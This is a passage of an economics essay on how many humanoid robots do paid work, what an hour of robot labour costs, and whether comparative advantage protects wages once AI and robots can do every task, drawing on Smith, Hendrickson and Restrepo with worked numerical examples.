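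Orders and factory capacity are even weaker evidence. UBTECH, another Chinese maker, opened a plant in September 2026 meant to build more than 10,000 robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). It delivered about 1,000 in the first half of that year. The gap is wider at Agility Robotics, an American company that went public in November at a valuation of $2.5 billion. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Agility had revenue of $174,362, sold no robots, and had three at its flagship customer. It also had a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, but the order came from a related party and was for shipment in 2027.

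Alex Zhou, the founder of LinkerBot, puts the 2025 figure at about 20,000 humanoids installed worldwide, which is higher than the IFR's estimate, but says only the low thousands are actually working. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) likewise found most of the machines in labs and showrooms. Broader estimates differ a good deal on how many humanoids exist, but they agree that few do ordinary paid work.

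Shipment figures also don't show how well the robots work. In a demonstration, a robot has to finish a task only once, perhaps after several attempts, but a customer needs to know how often it will fail over a whole shift. In a December 2026 headline, the industry site HumanoidMegaHub credited RoboForce with 99.9% success, but such a figure means little without the task and the setting. If a robot performs one action every ten seconds, a 99.9% success rate means a failure about every 2.8 hours. At 99%, it fails about every 17 minutes. If each failure takes a person five minutes to fix, one person could look after about 33 robots at 99.9% but only three at 99%.

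A robot's success rate on one production line may not apply elsewhere. Parts on a line arrive in the same position and the lighting rarely changes, but kitchens have different cupboards and may have toys on the floor. A robot in an unfamiliar home can fail in ways its makers never tested, so it needs a person who can step in.

### What an hour of robot work costs

The cost of using a robot depends on its price, the supervision it needs and its speed. For each hour of human work that it replaces:

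cost = (price ÷ lifetime hours + supervisor's hourly pay ÷ robots per supervisor) ÷ speed relative to a person

A $50,000 robot that works 5,000 hours a year for four years costs $2.50 an hour. A supervisor who earns $30 an hour and looks after five robots adds $6, for a total of $8.50. If the robot works half as fast as a person, it costs $17 to do what a person does in an hour.

Robot prices vary widely in 2026. AgiBot shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of the year and had revenue of close to $300 million, or about $31,000 per humanoid, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Some of the revenue may have come from other products, and the average includes robots built for shows, so a model for factory work could cost more. An ordinary industrial robot costs about the same. In *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, the IFR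 values industrial robot installations at $16.7 billion, or between $28,000 and $31,000 each, depending on whether one divides by the number installed in 2025 or 2024. Agility's order works out at $300,000 a robot, though it may include more than the machines.

The table starts from AgiBot's average of $31,000 and keeps the other assumptions the same, except where the first column gives a change.

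| Case | Machine, per hour | Supervision, per hour | Speed | Cost of an hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $31,000 robot | $1.55 | $6.00 | 50% | $15.10 |
| Robot is free | $0.00 | $6.00 | 50% | $12.00 |
| Robot costs $300,000 | $15.00 | $6.00 | 50% | $42.00 |
| Works 2,000 hours a year | $3.88 | $6.00 | 50% | $19.75 |
| One robot per supervisor | $1.55 | $30.00 | 50% | $63.10 |
| 20 robots per supervisor | $1.55 | $1.50 | 50% | $6.10 |
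| A quarter of human speed | $1.55 | $6.00 | 25% | $30.20 |
| Human speed | $1.55 | $6.00 | 100% | $7.55 |
| Human speed, 20 per supervisor | $1.55 | $1.50 | 100% | $3.05 |

Speed has the largest proportional effect, because doubling it halves the total cost. For a $31,000 robot, supervision makes up about 80% of the cost and the machine makes up the rest. Doubling the number of robots per supervisor would save $6, while halving the robot's price would save only $1.55. For a $300,000 robot, the machine makes up over 70% of the cost.

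These figures leave out repairs, electricity, installation, insurance and interest. If those costs equalled the price of the robot, the $15.10 would rise to $18.20, which could still be less than the cost of a worker in a high-wage country. The assumption of 5,000 hours a year is more doubtful, because it means almost 14 hours of work every day. A warehouse that runs day and night might use a robot that much, but a restaurant or a small workshop probably couldn't.

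The amount of supervision robots need also determines how much of the link between spending and jobs survives. Suppose extra orders require physical work that would take people 100 hours. Robots working at half human speed would need 200 hours, and with one supervisor for every five robots, people would be paid for 40 hours of supervision. The extra spending would still create work for people, but less than half as much as before. If the robots worked at human speed and each supervisor oversaw 20 of them, it would create only five hours. Extra orders stop creating work in the workplace only when supervision no longer grows with output, and even then people may still have jobs making and repairing the robots.

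### How fast robots could take over physical work

Kording and Marinescu expect robots to improve much more slowly than AI. They cite estimates that the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. The price of a robot therefore halved about every 13 years, while the price of having AI do a given task has recently halved about every six months. If both trends continue, AI will finish automating the intelligence sector long before robots make much progress in the physical one.

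But the robot's price is not the main obstacle in the break-even example, where even a free robot would cost $12 to do an hour of human work. Faster robots and less supervision would save more than a lower price, and both depend partly on software. A reader of Kording's newsletter objected on similar grounds that if robots lack intelligence more than they lack good hardware, capable AI should speed up robotics almost as much as office work, and all wages would fall. The reader had in mind drones and factories designed by AI as well as humanoids. Machines could replace much of a plumber's work without entering a house, by fitting the pipes in bathrooms that are built in a factory and shipped finished.

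One way to test whether robots can do physical work is to have a person control one remotely. If the person can do the job well through the robot's cameras and hands, the hardware is good enough and the robot needs better software. If the person keeps dropping screws, better software may not help much. The result probably varies by task. Moving boxes takes little dexterity, whereas reaching behind a sink to tighten a nut by feel takes strong, sensitive fingers that fit into a small space.

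Another reason to expect fast progress is that companies are collecting the data robots need. Language models learned from an enormous amount of existing text, but there is no comparable record of how objects feel and move when someone handles them. Many of the humanoids that aren't doing productive work are helping to create one. Yang reports that Leju, a Chinese company, has robots in data-collection centres across the country, and that shops, including unstaffed pharmacies, are also used for training. Once one robot has learned a task, its maker can copy the software to every robot with similar hardware, while each new plumber has to learn the trade from the beginning. AgiBot's executives told China Daily, in *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026), that the industry would move from testing to large-scale commercial use in 2026. AgiBot sells robots, so its executives have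 an interest in predicting this, and the third-quarter figures support them only if one includes theme parks.

Even very capable robots would take time to build, and how much time depends far more on how fast production grows than on how many robots are in use today. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, and by Kording and Marinescu's measure 30% of them, about 48 million, have physical jobs. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year at half human speed does 2,500 hours of human work, about as much as 1.25 full-time workers, so replacing all 48 million would take about 38 million robots. Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million humanoids by 2030, according to Reuters. If makers shipped that many every year and each lasted four years, there would never be more than 4.8 million in service worldwide, enough to replace about 6 million workers. If shipments instead doubled every year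 after 2030, the number in service would pass 38 million in 2035.

Robots could raise that growth rate by building other robots. Suppose 60% of a $31,000 robot's price goes to workers along the supply chain, who earn $15 an hour. Building it takes about 1,240 hours of human work, so a robot that works 2,500 hours a year could do the work needed to build two more. The number of robots could triple every year, before allowing for limits on energy and materials. But this requires robots that can do nearly every job in the chain, including mining and repairing the machines that make computer chips. If they could do only 90% of the work, each new robot would still need 124 hours of human work, and a shortage of people to do it would delay the rest.

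Safety could slow adoption even where robots are capable enough. Engineers can test a conventional industrial robot by checking its programmed movements, and can fence it off. A robot that chooses its own movements might do something that never came up in testing, possibly next to a customer or a child. The IFR warns that autonomy makes testing and human oversight more complex but also more necessary, and calls for safety certification and clear liability rules. If a robot drops a heavy box on someone, the injured person could blame the maker, the software supplier or the company using it. Until courts and insurers have settled who pays, a cautious employer may keep a supervisor for every few robots even if the robots rarely fail, and supervision is the larger cost in the break-even example.

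In *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*, a May 2026 release, the IFR rules out mass adoption of humanoids in the near and medium term, either as universal factory helpers or in private homes. It expects conventional industrial robots to remain the backbone of manufacturing because they are faster and more precise at repetitive work, and it expects wide use of AI in those robots to take another five to ten years. The IFR represents an industry that earns most of its money from conventional robots, so it has a financial reason to doubt humanoids. Still, its forecast fits the small number of humanoids in paid factory work better than AgiBot's does.

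Companies also tend to replace equipment slowly. The IFR's figures for 2025 imply that only about 4% of industrial robots went out of service that year, and a firm with a working production line has little reason to scrap it because a better robot has come out. By contrast, a company can switch its office software to a new AI model in an afternoon. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog, Noahpinion, that artificial general intelligence has already arrived, and yet people "still live basically the same lives", driving to work or taking the train. The most capable AI is still very new, so this is only weak evidence about the next ten years. New warehouses and factories can be designed around robots, but most homes were built long before robots. Extra spending on repairing old houses could therefore keep creating jobs for years after extra spending on manufactured goods had stopped doing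 so.

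## What comparative advantage guarantees and what it does not

Many economists would still expect people to have jobs even if machines did every kind of work better than people. Their reason is comparative advantage, a principle of trade that David Ricardo set out in 1817.

A grower has an absolute advantage in bananas if they can grow more in an hour than someone else, and a comparative advantage if they give up less of something else to grow each one, which economists call a lower opportunity cost. Josh Hendrickson's *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (2026) illustrates the difference with two people. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty is better at both, but she gives up only two carrots for each banana, while Adam gives up four. Together they can produce more if Betty grows bananas and Adam grows carrots. Then Adam discovers a technology that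 lets him grow ten times as much of either crop. He is now far better than Betty at both, but he still gives up four carrots for each banana, so he should still grow carrots while Betty grows bananas.

### The argument from scarce compute

Noah Smith applied this reasoning to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (March 2024). He accepted that AI may become better than people at every task. But AI needs compute, which is limited at any given time, while human brains and muscles do not. Using compute for one job therefore means giving up its use for another, and the value of the best alternative use is its opportunity cost.

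In Smith's example, a certain amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value by acting as a doctor for a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 by acting as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. The AI is five times as productive at medicine, but using it for the appointment means giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, the human has to do something worth less than $200, and the total is below $1,200.

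The example assumes more engineering worth $2,000 than the available compute can do. With enough compute, its owners would finish that work and turn to less valuable uses, and eventually a $1,000 appointment would be the best use left. Smith replies that a world with more AI is also richer, and that people would spend their new wealth, which would raise the value of AI's best uses and make it wasteful to use AI for anything else.

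Smith also expects the remaining human jobs to pay well. If output per person reached $10 million a year, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But a customer who can afford a $300 haircut has no reason to buy one if a machine gives a better haircut for $5. High pay requires either that the machine's time be too valuable to spend on cutting hair or that customers want a human barber.

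When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he complained that most people had read it as a promise of good jobs however capable AI became. He had claimed only that such a future was possible, and that one way to reach it was a limit on the total amount of AI that did not apply to people. Such a limit could arise because compute is hard to make, or because governments restrict the land and energy that data centres can use. As evidence that compute is hard to make, he cited Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over the same period, so he inferred that something other than energy is holding back the supply of chips.

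### How wages adjust

Textbook examples of comparative advantage start by assuming that everyone works. They show who should do what, but a person whom nobody wants to hire at the going wage has no place in them. Hendrickson fills this gap with a rule for when firms use people. They do so for a task whenever

wage ÷ worker's output per hour < price of compute ÷ AI's output per unit of compute

When AI gets better at every task, the right-hand side falls for every task, and at existing wages firms might prefer AI for everything. Firms would then want more compute and fewer workers, which would raise the price of compute relative to wages until people were again cheaper for some tasks. Like Acemoglu and Restrepo, Hendrickson expects low wages to encourage firms to invent new tasks for people, and adds that a richer economy would divide work more finely.

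On this account, machines that are better at everything cause lasting unemployment only if something stops wages from falling far enough. But Hendrickson acknowledges that comparative advantage is "hardly something to hang one's hat on" if everyone lives at subsistence level.

### An economy with two goods

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 units of good A or 20 units of good B, while a person can make 2 units of A or 1 of B. The machine is 50 times better at making A and 20 times better at making B. But each unit of B the machine makes means 5 fewer units of A, while each unit the person makes means only 2 fewer, so the person has a comparative advantage in B.

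The price of B settles between 2 A and 5 A. Below 2 A, people would earn more by making A, and above 5 A, machine owners would switch from A to B and bring the price down. The exact price depends on how many machines there are and what customers want. The table assumes 100 people who each work for an hour, and customers who spend half their money on each good.

| Machine-hours | Who makes B | Hourly pay, in A | Total output, valued in A | Labour share |
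|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People | 2 | 200 | 100% |
| 1 | People | 2 | 300 | 67% |
| 2 | People | 2 | 400 | 50% |
| 3 | People | 3 | 600 | 50% |
| 5 | People | 5 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 10 | Both | 5 | 1,500 | 33% |
| 100 | Both | 5 | 10,500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | Both | 5 | 100,500 | 0.5% |

With one machine-hour, people still have to make some A, and they earn 2 A an hour whichever good they make. From two machine-hours to five, machines make all the A and people make all the B. Each additional machine-hour then makes B scarcer relative to A, so pay rises in step with output. Beyond five machine-hours, it is worth using some machines to make B. The price of B then stays at 5 A, and so does the hourly pay of someone who makes one B an hour.

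If the machines become ten times better at making both goods, each can produce 1,000 A or 200 B in an hour, so a machine still gives up 5 A to make one B. Ten machine-hours now produce the equivalent of 10,000 A instead of 1,000 A, while people still earn 5 A an hour. Hendrickson's rule gives the same answer. The rent on a machine rises from 100 A an hour to 1,000 A, so wages fall by 90% relative to that rent but still buy as much as before.

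People gain from trading with the machines. Someone working alone who spends half an hour on each good gets 1 A and half a B. Someone who earns 5 A by making B can buy half a B and still have 2.5 A left.

Extra demand for B stops raising pay once machines also make B. Suppose customers decide to spend 60% of their money on B instead of 50%. With three machine-hours, only people make B, so its price rises from 3 A to 4.5 A and pay rises by half. With ten machine-hours, the same change raises sales of B from 150 to 180, but machines make all 30 extra units and pay stays at 5 A. This is a weak break, even though the extra demand is for the good that people make.

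This result also limits an argument in *You are not a horse* (2026), by the economist Brian Albrecht. He says that when automation makes some products cheap, people spend the savings on things that are hard to automate, where human workers still have a comparative advantage. Most American consumer spending went on physical goods in 1929, and roughly two-thirds now goes on services, where employees receive a larger share of the value produced. That shift helped workers because machines could not yet provide most of those services, as in the row with three machine-hours. In the rows with ten or more machine-hours, customers could keep spending more on B without raising anyone's pay.

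### Why machines don't leave one good to people

Comparative advantage does not guarantee that machines will make one thing and people another, though many people expect it to. In slides for a talk on AI and work, the economist Pascual Restrepo imagines AI making the bread and people making the wine. He asks what good such a world would be if more machines meant more and more bread but no more wine, so somebody would eventually use a machine to make wine.

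The two-good example shows why machine owners would start making B. Suppose there are 100 machine-hours, all spent making A, while people make all the B. The economy then produces 10,000 A and only 100 B. Since customers spend equally on both, a B sells for 100 A, and people earn 100 A an hour. An owner who switches one machine-hour to B gives up 100 A and gets 20 B, worth about 1,650 A even after the extra supply lowers the price. Other owners do the same until a B is worth only 5 A, when machines are making 950 of the 1,050 units of B.

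Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that Ricardo's principle does not require both sides to specialise. In the original example with two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises. If one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. The small country specialises and has to accept that price, and people would be in the same position in an economy full of capable machines.

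Restrepo makes an exception for work that the economy doesn't need to expand. If people were content with a fixed amount of wine, its price might never rise enough to justify using machines, and people might keep making it. That would preserve some familiar jobs but wouldn't make them well paid, because machines would take over the work if wages rose above the cost of using machines.

### How much pay the principle guarantees

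A person in the two-good economy never earns less than he or she could produce alone. Restrepo proves a similar result for a much more general economy, using a thought experiment. Suppose a small but representative group of workers leaves to live in a "no-AGI zone", where they produce as people did before the new technology. The rest of the economy loses what they added to its output, which in a competitive market equals their wages. If they could produce more in the zone than they earned outside it, moving them there would raise total output. But competitive markets already make total output as large as it can be, so the workers can't produce more in the zone than they earned outside it. Total wages must therefore be at least as high as in the old economy.

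This guarantee is real but weaker than it appears, because the old economy in the proof has no compute. In the earlier example with one worker and ten machines, complete automation returned the wage to its starting level, more than two-thirds below its peak, and that still satisfies Restrepo's guarantee. Today's workers already use many machines, so what they could earn without any is a poor guide to whether they will keep their current pay.

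The guarantee also covers workers only as a group, so some could lose a great deal as long as others gained even more. Restrepo's proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If people in the zone also needed land and energy, they would have to compete for them with the owners of AI.

Pay can fall even while it stays above the guaranteed minimum. Suppose machines become five times better at B but no better at A, so that an hour of machine time yields 100 A or 100 B. A machine now gives up only 1 A to make each B, so people's comparative advantage switches to A, and they earn 2 A an hour instead of 5. B is cheaper too, but not by enough to make up for the lower pay. An hour's pay used to buy 2.5 A and half a B, which together now cost 3 A. People are still better off than they would be alone. Smith worries about such reversals, and imagines medicine becoming a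 job for AI and then returning to people ten years later, when most medical schools would have declined and few people would know how to do the job.

Critics argue that comparative advantage does not guarantee a living wage. Charles Dillon, in *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, writes that it determines which producer should do which task, not what anyone earns. He notes that about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet today, even though the principle applies to them too. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, argues that a job can always be created for someone willing to accept a low enough wage, so the existence of work is little comfort.

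Comparative advantage also does not necessarily leave people with pleasant or highly skilled work. The labour economist Richard Freeman made this argument in 2016 in *Harvard economist Richard Freeman on the risks of robotization of the economy*. If a robot is twice as good as a person at driving but only 50% better at picking blueberries, the robot should drive and the person should pick the berries. Robots could also turn out to be relatively better at designing cars than at assembling them, which would leave people with the assembly work even if they would rather design.

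Defenders of comparative advantage mostly concede that it doesn't set a particular wage. A May 2026 article on the economics website Econlib says the principle doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains from trade. A more hopeful reply is that machines would also make goods cheaper, so a lower dollar wage might buy as much as before. But the wage in the two-good example is paid in goods, and it still stops growing.

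The example does not support Dillon's claim that pay could fall to zero. Someone who can make 2 A or 1 B alone will not accept less from an employer. For pay to fall below that level, people would also have to lose the means to work for themselves. Barnett's argument for such low pay does depend on scarce land and other resources, as well as cheap AI.

Dillon suspects that most of the disagreement is about what AI will be able to do, and that few people really disagree about the economics. But Smith grants that AI may become better than people at everything, and he and Dillon disagree instead about how cheap and plentiful it will be.

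### The cost of hiring people, and minimum wages

In the two-good economy, a person takes an hour to make a unit of B, which a machine can make in three minutes. Hiring the person for that hour saves three minutes of machine time. If a machine has to spend more than three minutes explaining the job and checking the result, the person isn't worth hiring even for free. If machines become ten times faster at making B but take just as long to deal with each worker, the limit drops to 18 seconds.

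A reader of *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a February 2026 essay, objected in a comment that people would be so slow and error-prone that using them for anything important would create more work for AI than it saved. Albrecht expects people to keep working, but he accepts part of this objection. If a person and an AI together produce only slightly more than the AI alone, the difference won't cover the person's wage.

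Defenders reply that people can sometimes save more than they cost because of what they know or the errors they prevent. In Econlib's example, algorithms now read chest X-rays better than radiologists do, but radiologists also talk to patients, coordinate with other doctors and judge whether an abnormality needs treatment. The compute needed to replace that work could instead be used to read thousands of other scans. Albrecht adds that a serious error in surgery, aviation or structural engineering can cost far more than a firm would save by using AI alone, so firms will keep people in charge however cheap AI becomes.

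These are good reasons to expect human supervision while people still notice things that machines miss. They are much weaker if machines are better at everything, because then machines are also better at finding errors. A law requiring a human supervisor could still preserve the job, but because of a political choice rather than comparative advantage. People could also avoid some hiring costs by working for themselves and selling finished goods, since a buyer of pottery only needs to inspect the pot. That wouldn't help someone who works inside a company's systems or alongside its robots.

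Hendrickson's adjustment works only if wages can fall and people will accept lower pay. If the minimum wage in the two-good economy were 6 A an hour, employers would hire nobody once machines could supply B for 5 A. An unemployment benefit worth more than 5 A would have much the same effect, because people would have no financial reason to take a job.

A defender can fairly answer that the minimum wage would be causing this unemployment, and that governments could offset it with a wage subsidy. In the economy with 100 machine-hours, a subsidy of 1 A per hour of work would let employers pay 6 A while spending only 5 A themselves. For 100 people, the subsidy would cost 100 A, less than 1% of total output. But most of the money would have to come from the owners of machines, so workers' pay would depend on taxes as well as trade.

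### Machines that can be copied

Comparative advantage matters because a producer who does one thing can't do another at the same time. The reader who doubted that people would be worth hiring also questioned this premise. The reader argued that if AI systems and their hardware can be copied almost endlessly, their owners can double the number of machines and do both tasks, so opportunity cost falls to zero.

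Hendrickson and Smith give essentially the same reply. Copying software may cost almost nothing, but each copy needs compute to run. More copies therefore increase demand for compute, which tends to raise its price relative to wages. Smith insists that no amount of AI would make comparative advantage irrelevant.

In the two-good economy, they are right that opportunity cost never reaches zero. However many machine-hours are available, using one to make 20 B means giving up 100 A. But Smith also claims that the opportunity cost of AI would keep rising "without limit" as AI produced more, which the example does not support. The cost of a B stays at 5 A however many machines there are. It would rise only if machines improved faster at making A than at making B. If they could make 1,000 A an hour but still only 20 B, a person could earn 50 A an hour, though that would still buy only one B. Smith's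 optimism about pay therefore depends on AI improving most at work that people don't do.

A limit on how small transistors can get doesn't put a nearby limit on the amount of AI. Econlib argues that cheap compute is approaching physical limits. It reports that the cost of running an AI system as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024, and says that shrinking transistor spacing from today's 48 nanometres or so to the width of a carbon atom would improve density by only about 140 times. But that figure compares lengths, and transistors can shrink in two dimensions, so about 20,000 times as many would fit into the same area. Better software can also reduce the compute that a task needs, and companies can build more chips of the kind they already make.

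In March 2024, Steve Newman, a technology blogger, asked Smith by email why someone who cared only about wealth would use resources to feed and house workers when the same resources could build more chip factories. *Conversation with Noah Smith* reproduces the exchange. Newman agreed that compute is limited at any given moment, but said that over a longer period the greatest opportunity cost might be the factories one failed to build. Smith answered that this depended on the technology. He agreed that manufacturers could keep building factories despite their rising cost, so Rock's Law may slow the growth of compute without stopping it.

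Smith and Newman ended up agreeing that there should be plenty of work for people if some natural limit prevents ever more resources from being turned into AI, though Newman didn't expect a serious natural limit. They also agreed that a legal limit, such as a cap on electricity for data centres, could have the same effect. Failing both, governments could share out the wealth, for example by nationalising natural resources and paying everyone a dividend. Without any of these, a large part of the population could become very poor, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills of every kind.

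A legal limit on machine-hours would raise pay only if it were tight. In the two-good economy, pay rises with output only while there are fewer than five machine-hours for every 100 hours of human work. A cap at ten would leave pay at 5 A, the same as with no cap. If machines became ten times better at both goods, the threshold would fall from five machine-hours to half an hour, so to keep pay growing with output, a government would have to keep lowering the cap as the technology improved.

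## Pay capped by the cost of the machine

In the economy with two goods, pay stopped rising once it equalled what a machine could produce in the time a worker saved it. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo proves that a similar ceiling applies in an economy with any number of tasks and skills. People can still find work there, but growth eventually stops raising their pay.

### The two premises

Restrepo's first premise is that a finite amount of compute can do every task people now do. The premise is only about what is technically possible, so firms may still find it cheaper to employ people. For example, if replacing one therapist took a whole data centre, the premise would still be true, but the therapist would keep the job.

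The premise includes physical work, because computers can control machinery. For physical tasks, Restrepo counts the energy machines use as part of compute. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the paper on their economics podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, and Benzell finds it more useful to think of this bundle as robots. Either way, the premise fails for plumbing until a machine can do a plumber's job at some finite cost.

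Restrepo also includes work that seems to need a human touch. He imagines an AI system that matches a team of the world's best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. He doubts that many people would insist on a human. Customers may disagree, but in his model a preference for humans only raises the amount of compute a machine needs.

The second premise is that compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could do about 10^15 calculations a second in 1980, 10^18 in 2007 and 10^21 by 2023. He thinks at most 10^54 might eventually be possible, but he ignores this limit because it is so distant.

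### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand as the economy grows, or its price will rise without limit. Supplementary work can stay fixed in quantity while everything else grows, and its price stops rising. His examples of bottleneck work include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. Arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of judges may be supplementary, though he stresses that this depends on what people want in the future.

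The word "bottleneck" confused some of the economists who heard Restrepo present the paper. According to Fradkin, they took it to mean a small step that still needs a person in an otherwise automatic process, such as giving an AI system a bank account number. Restrepo means work that the economy has to keep expanding, whether people or machines do it.

Work is supplementary only if there is a price above which even very rich customers would rather go without its product. Benzell suggested a looser test, that other things can easily replace the product, but easy replacement only slows the rise in price. Suppose customers can switch between handmade furniture and other goods fairly easily, with an elasticity of substitution of 2. If the supply of furniture stays fixed while the economy grows 100-fold, the price of furniture still rises tenfold, and it keeps rising as the economy grows.

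### Why machines take over all the bottleneck work

If both premises hold, output can grow without limit. Owners could spread their compute across every task, and doubling that compute would double what the machines produced.

Suppose that only people grow food. Food is a bottleneck, and the number of people limits how much they can grow, so its price must keep rising. An extra unit of compute doesn't become more valuable in its other uses, because compute keeps getting more abundant. Eventually an hour of farm work is worth more than the compute needed to replace it, and the owners of compute move some of it into farming. The same argument applies to every other bottleneck, so people and machines can't each specialise permanently in different bottleneck work. People may continue to farm alongside the machines, but customers no longer depend on human farmers for more food.

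### What a worker is then worth

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo shows that the economy approaches this formula:

output = A × (compute + compute equivalent of all workers)

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds. A worker's compute equivalent is the amount of compute a machine would need to replace that person. Someone who does a job that would take a machine 10 units leaves those 10 units free for something else, so the economy produces as much as it would with 10 more units of compute. In a competitive market:

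wage = A × worker's compute equivalent

If a worker can do several tasks, the cap on their pay depends on the task that would take a machine the most compute. An accountant who can also repair roofs should repair roofs if that takes a machine more compute than accounting, regardless of how long the accountancy training took.

The plus sign in the first formula breaks the link between growth and pay. In the earlier economy with one worker and ten machines, extra machines raised the wage as long as enough tasks were left to the worker, because those tasks became scarcer. Here machines can do the worker's tasks too, so extra compute adds to output without making the worker scarcer.

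Suppose A is 1 and the economy has 100 people each worth 10 units of compute and another 100 each worth 2. Their total pay is 1,200.

| Compute | Output | Total pay | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 50% |
| 12,000 | 13,200 | 1,200 | 9% |
| 120,000 | 121,200 | 1,200 | 1% |

Output grows about 50-fold between the first row and the last, but people in the first group still earn 10 each and people in the second still earn 2. If the owners of compute spend their new income on things people make, firms meet the extra orders with machines, because no firm will pay a worker 11 when it can buy the same work from a machine for 10.

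This is a weak break rather than a strong one because everyone can still find work. A firm saves money by hiring someone from the first group for slightly less than 10. The formula doesn't show whether 10 or 2 is enough to live on.

It also leaves out the compute needed to instruct and check people. At 2 units per person, this would reduce pay to 8 in the first group and to nothing in the second. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said that a person who does one step of a machine-run process could also lower the quality of the whole product or slow its production.

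### Better algorithms and faster science

Better software doesn't necessarily reduce pay. If every task needed half as much compute, each worker would be worth half as many units of compute, but each unit would produce twice as much, so pay would stay the same. Pay would fall if the improvement came mainly in the tasks that people do. Restrepo rules out an endless fall by assuming that the compute needed for each task eventually settles at a final level.

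*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) drops that assumption and lets machines keep improving as they gather data. It proves that if machines' productivity at almost every task keeps growing at roughly the same pace, machines become cheaper than people for almost every task, and labour can't keep a positive share of income.

Restrepo also considers an economy where AI does scientific research, in which pay can grow. New knowledge makes both people and machines more productive, so it raises wages and output. How fast knowledge grows depends on how much harder new ideas become to find. Under one plausible assumption about this, if compute grew by 20% a year, knowledge would grow by 10% a year and output by about 30%. Wages in production would also grow by 10% a year, but the labour share would still fall towards zero.

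Pay in the table therefore stays constant only because research is left out. The version with research still has a weak break, because workers gain from discoveries instead of extra spending.

### Why the jobs that machines leave alone pay less

Some supplementary work may stay entirely in human hands, but the cost of replacing the people who do it with machines would still cap their pay. Suppose a machine would need 10 units of compute to replace a potter, at a cost of 10. If potters earned 12, someone would set up machines to make pots and undercut them. If nobody has done this, potters must earn less than 10, perhaps 7. Restrepo's explanation is that enough people are willing to make pots to keep the price low, so owners of compute can earn more by using it elsewhere.

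A fashion for handmade pots could still raise potters' pay from 7 to 10. The link between spending and pay would hold for this work up to that point, but beyond it machines would make the extra pots.

Lichtenberg (2026) covered this part of the paper in *Fortune*, in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*. The headline is stronger than Restrepo's claim. He calls it an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work will never be automated, and his proofs don't show how much of it is supplementary. Lichtenberg is right that, under Restrepo's result, a job can survive automation without sharing in growth. For example, a customer-support worker might keep the same job for an entire career and never get a real pay rise.

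### What "better off" compares

Restrepo's guarantee for workers is that total wages at every date are at least as high as in an economy with no compute. It doesn't cover each worker's wage, and it leaves out income from owning compute, which would add to the gains of anyone who owns some.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a formal comment on the chapter, that today's economy is already partly automated, so it is unclear whether completing the automation would raise wages. In the economy with one worker and ten machines, the guarantee held even though pay fell far below its peak.

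Thompson and colleagues also question Restrepo's assumption that workers would receive the full value of what they add to output. If a few owners of AI became rich enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules that set pay.

Benzell objects that Restrepo treats people's skills as given, when they depend on investment in training and tools. If AI offers a much better return, investors may stop paying for either. Workers could then end up less capable than workers were before AI, and the old economy would no longer exist for them to return to.

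### Gradual and sudden transitions

Pay might reach the ceiling slowly or all at once, depending on whether the software or the compute becomes available first. For example, a worker might be able to keep accounts, which takes a machine 2 units of compute, or negotiate contracts, which takes 10.

In a gradual transition, software can already do both jobs, but compute is scarce. As compute becomes cheaper, machines start to keep accounts and workers gradually move into negotiating. During this move, their pay falls along with the cost of compute. Once they have all moved, pay rises again because the machines' growing output makes human negotiators scarcer. Machines start to negotiate only when pay has risen to the cost of 10 units of compute, so nobody suffers a sudden loss. Restrepo proves that total wages rise throughout such a transition, provided that more of one kind of work makes other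 kinds more valuable.

In a sudden transition, compute is already plentiful before any software can negotiate. Negotiators are scarce and might earn 30. When someone writes software that can do the job with 10 units of compute, negotiators' pay drops immediately to the cost of those units. If that cost is 10, they lose two-thirds of their income. Total wages may fall too if the new software produces only small savings. Inequality can rise sharply during the transition, because people whose work machines can't yet do earn large premiums that may disappear without warning.

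Lichtenberg sees signs of such premiums in the building trades, where workers on American data centres earn about 32% more than workers on other projects. A construction boom would raise their pay even if the theory were wrong, so this is weak evidence for it.

The price of compute is a more useful clue. It falls steadily in Restrepo's purely gradual transition, but it can jump in a sudden one, when new software gives compute a more valuable use. Patel pointed out that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. That suggests a mixture of the two, in which compute is scarce but improving software keeps making it more valuable.

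### Must machines be able to do everything?

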